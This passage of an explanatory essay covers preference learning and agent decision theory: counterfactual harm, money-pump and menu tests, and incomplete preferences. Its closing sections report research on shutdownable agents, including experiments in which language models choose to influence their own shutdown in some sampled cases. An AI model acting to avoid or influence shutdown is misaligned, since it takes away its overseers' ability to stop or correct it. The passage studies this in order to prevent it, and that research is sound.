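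*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the connection. If the best policy balances reward against randomness, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under that policy. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons without first fitting a reward, by making the actions in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected ones.

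The way people judge can also be changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved participants' choices closer to a chosen preference model, for example by teaching them the model beforehand. This makes the data easier to fit, but the designer has to decide which standard people should use.

### Counterfactual harm

Regret compares an action with the alternatives the agent could have chosen. Harm is usually a comparison with one particular alternative, such as leaving the patient untreated. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into an objective for an agent. They start from a widely held philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Let ā be a default action. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the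 harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) - U(y)),

where y* is an outcome that ā might have brought instead, P(y* | a, y) is its probability given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The maximum keeps harms separate from benefits, so the agent cannot cancel one patient's death with another's recovery. Benefit has the same formula with U(y) and U(y*) swapped.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

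| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live | Lives | 50% | 40% |
| Would live | Dies | 0% | 10% |
| Would die | Lives | 30% | 40% |
| Would die | Dies | 20% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently favour treatment 1.

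To express that preference, they have the agent maximise the expected value of U - λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

This objective cannot produce a cycle, because every action has a single score once the designer has chosen a default and a causal model. But the choice of default can determine which option the agent picks. With X, Y and Z from the regret example, the default causes no harm, and each of the other two causes an expected harm of 2/3. All three options have the same average payoff, so an agent with any positive λ keeps the default.

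### Objectives that score only what happened

A designer can get the same behaviour without counterfactuals by giving a lower reward for a death after treatment 2 than after treatment 1, as long as the drugs' effects stay the same. Suppose the effects swap, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%. The reward depends only on the treatment and the outcome, so every score is the same as before and the agent still chooses treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have recovered.

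Retraining on the new patients does not help, because the data look the same. An indifferent agent has no protection in either case.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. Their proof assumes a default and two other actions, where each action's worst outcome is worse than every other action's best. They show that any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour a strictly harmful action under some change in how actions affect outcomes. The only exception is an objective that always favours the default. Always choosing the default causes no harm by definition, but it never helps anyone.

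The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. Two drugs rarely exchange mechanisms while their survival rates stay the same. A designer can also make the outcome more detailed, for instance by recording whether a patient died of the disease or of a reaction to the drug. A penalty on drug reactions would then have handled the swap. Like adding a bit of memory to the patrol robot, adding detail works only for the cases the designer thought of. A recorded cause of death also doesn't show whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

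Another example compares aversion to harm with aversion to risk, a common approach to safety that ignores what would have happened otherwise. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 through a trade, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never chooses the guaranteed $10, because it cannot distinguish the market's risks from those it causes itself. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it. An agent averse to harm compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and by that comparison the trade can only help.

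Both conclusions depend on the numbers. If cancelling returned $70 instead of $80, an agent that subtracted 0.0035 times the variance would also choose the clever trade. The harm-averse agent chooses the clever trade only if λ is above about 12. Multiplying the investment by 20 adds $1,900 to the expected return and causes about $158 of expected harm, so an agent with a smaller λ takes the gamble.

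Richens and colleagues also applied their method to doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to clinical trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With zero dose as the default and λ = 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. A reduced dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average benefit, because near 19.3 mg the average effect is almost flat while the harm still rises steeply.

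### Which default?

The definition does not specify the default. For a new drug it may be a placebo, and for a doctor accused of negligence, Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice. The choice is more disputed in an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. An alert would give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob says that, if alerted, he could have swerved around the stationary car unhurt.

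| Default | Bob's injuries under the default | Did the car harm Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing | More severe | No |
| The car alerts Bob, who swerves as he claims | None | Yes |

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility rather than a default action, and say that an event harms a person when it causes their utility to fall below that level. They accept that people will disagree about the level, and regard this as a feature of the definition. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found. The patient's family may compare the result with a human diagnosis, while the hospital may compare it with what the system, which is usually more accurate than a human, could have achieved. The definition makes clear what they disagree about but doesn't settle it. An agent has to act before anyone does, so its designer has to choose the default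 level in advance.

Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate notion of causation, because simply comparing outcomes misses some harms. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so comparing outcomes reveals no harm. Beckers and colleagues ask what would have happened without the bombing while holding some other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths.

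The same problem affects treatment 2. It kills 20% of patients, but the measured harm is only 0.1 because half of them would have died anyway. If the drug killed a patient a day before the disease would have, the family may not accept that it did no harm. For more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues offer a version of their measure that depends on the causal path. They object that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for problems such as choosing a dose.

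### Which causal model?

The harm of an action also depends on facts that no experiment can observe directly, because nobody can both take a drug and go without it at the same time. A trial of either treatment would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. These figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2. The harm of treatment 2 would be 0 if the 20% it kills would all have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered. The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that the drug kills both kinds of patient at the same rate.

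The dose experiment's model similarly assumes that the random term in each patient's improvement is the same at every dose, so the term cancels when a patient is compared with the same patient at zero dose. If the model drew a new term for each dose, it would predict the same trial results, but more patients would appear to have done better without the drug. As with X, Y and Z, the result depends on how the outcomes are matched, and here the data cannot show which matching is correct.

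Richens and colleagues discuss using an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. If the agent knows only the survival rates, the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again have no reason to prefer the one that kills nobody.

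## Checking the finished agent for exploitable and unstable choices

A tester can also check an agent by watching what it chooses when offered a series of trades, or by altering the list of options and seeing whether its choice changes. These tests don't require access to the agent's comparison function, so they work on an agent that somebody else built.

### Offered trades

Suppose an agent follows the majority of the twelve annotators on every pair. A tester gives it response A and offers to replace it with C for one cent. The agent accepts, because eight of the twelve prefer C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It is now back to A, three cents poorer, and will accept the first offer again. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

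The loop sum, which is the total of the margins around the loop, measures how much the agent can lose per round. If the margins sum to 1 and the agent will pay up to a dollar per unit of margin, it can lose up to a dollar per round: 33 cents on the first swap, 50 on the second and 17 on the third. A small loop sum may not matter in practice. If a round yields at most 3 cents and costs the exploiter 5 cents to arrange, the exploiter loses money.

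The tester should also run the loop in the other direction, offering B in exchange for A, C for B, and A for C. The majority agent refuses all three trades. An agent that pays in both directions probably has no cycle and accepts whatever people offer it, a fault that needs a different repair.

### The argument that cycles are irrational

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such trades to argue that rational preferences never form a cycle. He charges a fee only on the last swap, since one payment is enough. The argument has six premises:

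1. Someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X after some small loss.
2. Only the options that are still open matter to a choice.
3. An agent that knows which offers are coming predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. If preferences force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
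6. The series of offers is possible.

The fifth premise makes the likelihood of the offers irrelevant, and a designer can do without it. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects, but for a designer the likelihood matters a great deal. A purchasing agent that negotiates with strangers will meet people who look for cycles, while a robot that patrols two corridors probably won't.

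### Foresight, plans and the equilibrium rule

The third premise changes the outcome of the simple series. An agent that knows all three offers can see that, once it holds B, it will pay to get A back. Trading C for B would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, and it prefers C to that. So it swaps A for C, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a series of offers that exploits this agent as well. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter first asks for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, it may swap A for B, which ends the series. If it refuses again, it may swap A for C. The agent would take C at the last offer, so its second choice would be between B and C, and it would take B. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee, so it pays, although it could have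 kept A without paying by refusing every offer. Unlike an older pump with foresight, this one doesn't require the assumption that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice, because each choice the agent predicts would end the series.

The agent is right to pay at the first offer because it knows it will not keep A. Gustafsson objects to the preferences that put it in this position. If the agent has these preferences at every level of wealth, an exploiter can add earlier rounds until the agent pays more than a million dollars at the start.

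An agent can apply the equilibrium rule to whole plans instead of single swaps. In both series, the agent's plans end with A, B, C or A minus the fee. Everyone prefers A to A minus the fee, so if the fee is too small to affect any other comparison, the maximal lottery never selects the plan that ends with A minus the fee. It gives the other three their usual probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This protects the agent only if it keeps to the plan it has drawn.

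| How the agent decides | Fee on the last swap | Fee on the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each swap by itself | Pays, ends with A | Pays nothing, ends with C |
| Predicts its later choices | Pays nothing, ends with C | Pays, ends with A |
| Draws a new plan at every offer | Pays 5 times in 12 | Pays nothing, ends with C (2/3) or B (1/3) |
| Draws one plan and keeps to it | Pays nothing, ends with A (1/2), B (1/3) or C (1/6) | The same |

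The first and second agents are both exploitable, but a tester who tries only one series will pass one of them. The third agent fails because its options shrink as it trades. Once it has given up A for C, it can no longer get A without the fee, so the lottery gives A minus the fee a probability of 1/2. If it then swaps C for B, it takes the last offer with certainty. When the fee comes first, the agent keeps its money but loses the equilibrium's guarantee, because its mixture of C and B wins only a third of comparisons with B.

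The fourth agent, a resolute chooser, is safe in both series, but it must sometimes act against its own comparisons. If it has drawn B, it refuses to swap B for A at the end, though seven of the twelve annotators would accept. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of keeping to a plan and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. He argues that choosing against one's own preference is irrational. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, the old ones were evidently at fault. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it has used an option missing from the original problem, and an exploiter could charge for that option.

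These objections matter less to a designer, who cares more about what the agent does than about whether a philosopher would call it rational. In practice, though, the agent can plan only for offers it expects. One safeguard is to record what the agent has already held and forbid it from buying any of it back at a loss. But this rule would also stop the agent from buying back something that has since become more useful.

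### Why scalar agents pass

An agent that gives each option a fixed score and accounts for fees always passes the trading test. It accepts only swaps that raise its score, so it cannot return to its starting option with less money. If its scores are the rewards fitted to the annotators' comparisons, it swaps A for B and then refuses all further swaps.

An endless series of offers is an exception. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering more money, but anyone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. An agent that looks only one step ahead accepts every offer and pays the penalty. Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this loss, since an agent that predicts it will accept every offer should refuse the first.

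The money-pump test can reveal a cycle in an agent's preferences, but an agent without cycles can still pursue the wrong goal if its score is wrong. The admissions chatbot that never mentions the Pell Grant cannot be money-pumped, and neither can an agent that ranks every option backwards.

### Changed menus

The second test adds or removes an option that the agent did not choose and checks whether its choice among the rest changes. If the agent uses fixed scores, its choice can change only when there is a tie. An agent that follows the annotators' majorities on pairs must fail, because there is no Condorcet winner among the three responses. Whichever one it picks, the majority prefers one of the others, and the agent will switch to that one if the third is removed.

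| Menu | Fixed fitted rewards | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B | A (1/2), B (1/3), C (1/6) |
| A and B | B | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | Tie | C |

The scalar agent is stable here because it ignores the majority on the second row. If the developer refits the rewards to the comparisons among the remaining options, A gets a higher reward than B and the agent is no longer stable.

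This kind of movement reflects the cycle and does not count against the rule. A fairer test of the equilibrium rule is to remove an option to which it gave no probability. If nothing on the longer list beats a lottery, nothing on the shorter list does either, so the agent has no reason to change. The Borda rule can fail this test, as it did with the five people's colours. A rule based on regret against the best available option can fail it too. Near-copies need a separate test, because paraphrases can change which option a fitted reward ranks first.

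Sometimes what an option means depends on the alternatives. Gustafsson considers a person who prefers staying at home to a trip to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences only appear cyclic, because staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative was mountaineering. The person ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. A single score can represent this ranking. The remedy is the same as for the patrol robot, whose designer added the missing fact to its state.

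If "A when C was available" always counts as a different outcome from "A when B was available", no pattern of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. A designer can apply a similar limit by writing down, before the test, which facts about the available options are allowed to affect the choice.

A menu can also give the agent information. Suppose a dispatcher adds "wait at the depot" to the options of an agent routing a courier van, and the agent switches from the motorway to the back streets. It may have inferred that the dispatcher expects a traffic jam. To check, the tester can draw the menus at random and tell the agent so. If the agent still switches when the option is added, it was not responding to information.

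Testing an agent that chooses at random takes many trials. If the agent picks an option about half the time, the tester must present each menu about 390 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points in that rate. The tester should also shuffle the order of the options so that a preference for the first position isn't mistaken for an effect of the menu.

### Pairs that an agent leaves unranked

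An agent may also leave two options, A and B, unranked, like the person who could not compare justice with mercy. It may also have no preference between B and A minus a small fee. Suppose a tester offers this agent B in exchange for A, and then A minus the fee in exchange for B. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it accepts both offers a quarter of the time and ends up with A again, less the fee.

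Caution prevents this. Accepting the first offer can never lead to anything the agent prefers to A, and it can lead to something worse, so the agent should refuse. But Gustafsson constructs a series that exploits the caution. The agent holds A and gets four offers, each of which ends the series if it accepts:

1. A minus one fee.
2. A minus two fees.
3. B.
4. B minus one fee.

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep A or take B minus the fee. If it refused the third offer, it could therefore end up with something worse than B but not with anything it prefers to B, so it would take B. At the second offer, it might take either B or A minus two fees. If it refused the first offer, it could therefore end up with A minus two fees but not with anything it prefers to A minus one fee. So it accepts the first offer and pays one fee, although it could have kept A by refusing all four.

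The agent can avoid this series of trades, with little sacrifice, by keeping to a plan. It plans to refuse every offer and departs from the plan only if it prefers to. At the fourth offer it has no such preference, so it refuses. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, it never has to choose against its own preference. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if agents were firmly required to keep to their plans in this way, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan at the fourth offer. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule for choosing among whole plans that makes an agent both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

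### Whether agents fill their gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier written that nothing was wrong with such gaps, but he and a co-author withdraw that claim in this essay. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap its topping only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
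|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they leave anchovy unranked against the other two. Suppose that over 100 evenings John vetoes 40 swaps and David vetoes 20. They could agree that David gives up his veto and a coin toss decides whether John gives up his. On average, this turns 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, but 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, so each person gains 20 points of utility.

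The essay generalises this to any system that prefers one state to another but doesn't rank a third state against either. Such a system can shift probability from the worse state to the better one by filling in the missing rankings at random. Only preferences that a utility function can represent rule out this gain, so the essay concludes that other preferences are unstable.

Critics reply that the loss comes from the veto rule, under which John and David judge each offer as if it were the last. If they knew that a pepperoni offer would follow the anchovy one, they could compare whole plans. Both prefer ending with pepperoni to ending with mushroom, so they could accept the anchovy without ranking it against any other topping. If they don't know about the second offer, they have no reason to sign a contract.

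The essay anticipates part of this reply. It acknowledges that its traders are shortsighted when they trade and farsighted when they sign, but suggests that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight. It also assumes that both people expect the same offers. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect that training will fill the gaps in a shortsighted agent's preferences, but not that a competent agent must fill its own. Still, an agent has little reason to defend a gap, because filling it need not lead to any choice that the agent currently disprefers. A developer who wants the gaps to last should test for them again after further training, by offering each unranked pair with a small improvement to one option and then to the other.

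### Gaps that allow shutdown

The dispute matters in practice because of a proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025). An agent with a goal may resist shutdown because it can achieve more by running longer. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those that reach shutdown after the same number of steps. He counts an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses at random. An agent trained this way picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, an agent with no preference for longer trajectories lacks a common motive for resisting shutdown.

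In the real world an agent's actions usually change the probabilities of different lengths, without fixing the length itself. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, his requirement makes the agent ignore those probabilities. If X and Y have the same possible lengths l, it chooses X over Y when

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sums run over lengths and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at l. Among options with the same possible lengths, this is a scalar score. The gaps remain between options whose lengths differ.

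*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea. In one of its prompts, a model is drafting a speech and can spend effort to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Leave shutdown alone | Influence shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 60%, score 4 | 30%, score 3 |
| Late shutdown | 40%, score 9 | 70%, score 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Sum over lengths | 13 | 11 |

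An agent that maximises its expected score interferes, and Thornley's agent does not, because interfering lowers the score at both lengths.

The training reward makes repetition costly. The agent goes through the same environment many times without seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. In run i, collecting coins of value c earns

λ^(a - (i - 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for the long length and 1.11 for the short one. An agent that could remember would alternate, but this agent can only randomise. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs.

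In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues tested the reward on simple agents in a small grid world. Cullen and colleagues then tested it on neural networks, training them on 976 grids and evaluating them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality in bits, so with two lengths a score of 1 means an even split and 0 means always choosing the same length. Agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained on the reward being tested scored about 0.75. The latter also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the randomness may have prevented overfitting.

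A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two open language models, each with 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on choices between guaranteed outcomes, but the shutdown test used gambles like the one about the speech.

| Model | Neutrality, before and after | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
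| Qwen3-8B | 0.009, 0.998 | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709, 0.999 | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

This is encouraging, since the models had never trained on gambles, but their safety depends on how they choose their answers. A model that always takes its likeliest answer would almost never interfere. One that samples its answers, as deployed models often do, would interfere in 30% or 23% of cases, while the theory requires that it never interfere. Given ten independent opportunities at 30% each, it would have about a 3% chance of never interfering.

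The controls suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every length, as Thornley's theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone whatever the consequences. That error is safe but makes the model less useful. The study has no language model fine-tuned on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so it can't show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

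Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for agents with the wrong goals but doesn't correct those goals, so an agent trained this way could still use the time it has to pursue the wrong score. In the language-model tests, the model also chooses only once per prompt, so they don't check how it handles a series of trades. A tester could offer a model a long task, then a short one in exchange, then the original long task with a lower score. A model that picks a length at random once and keeps to it never ends with the lower score, but one that picks again with even odds at each offer does so a quarter of the time.
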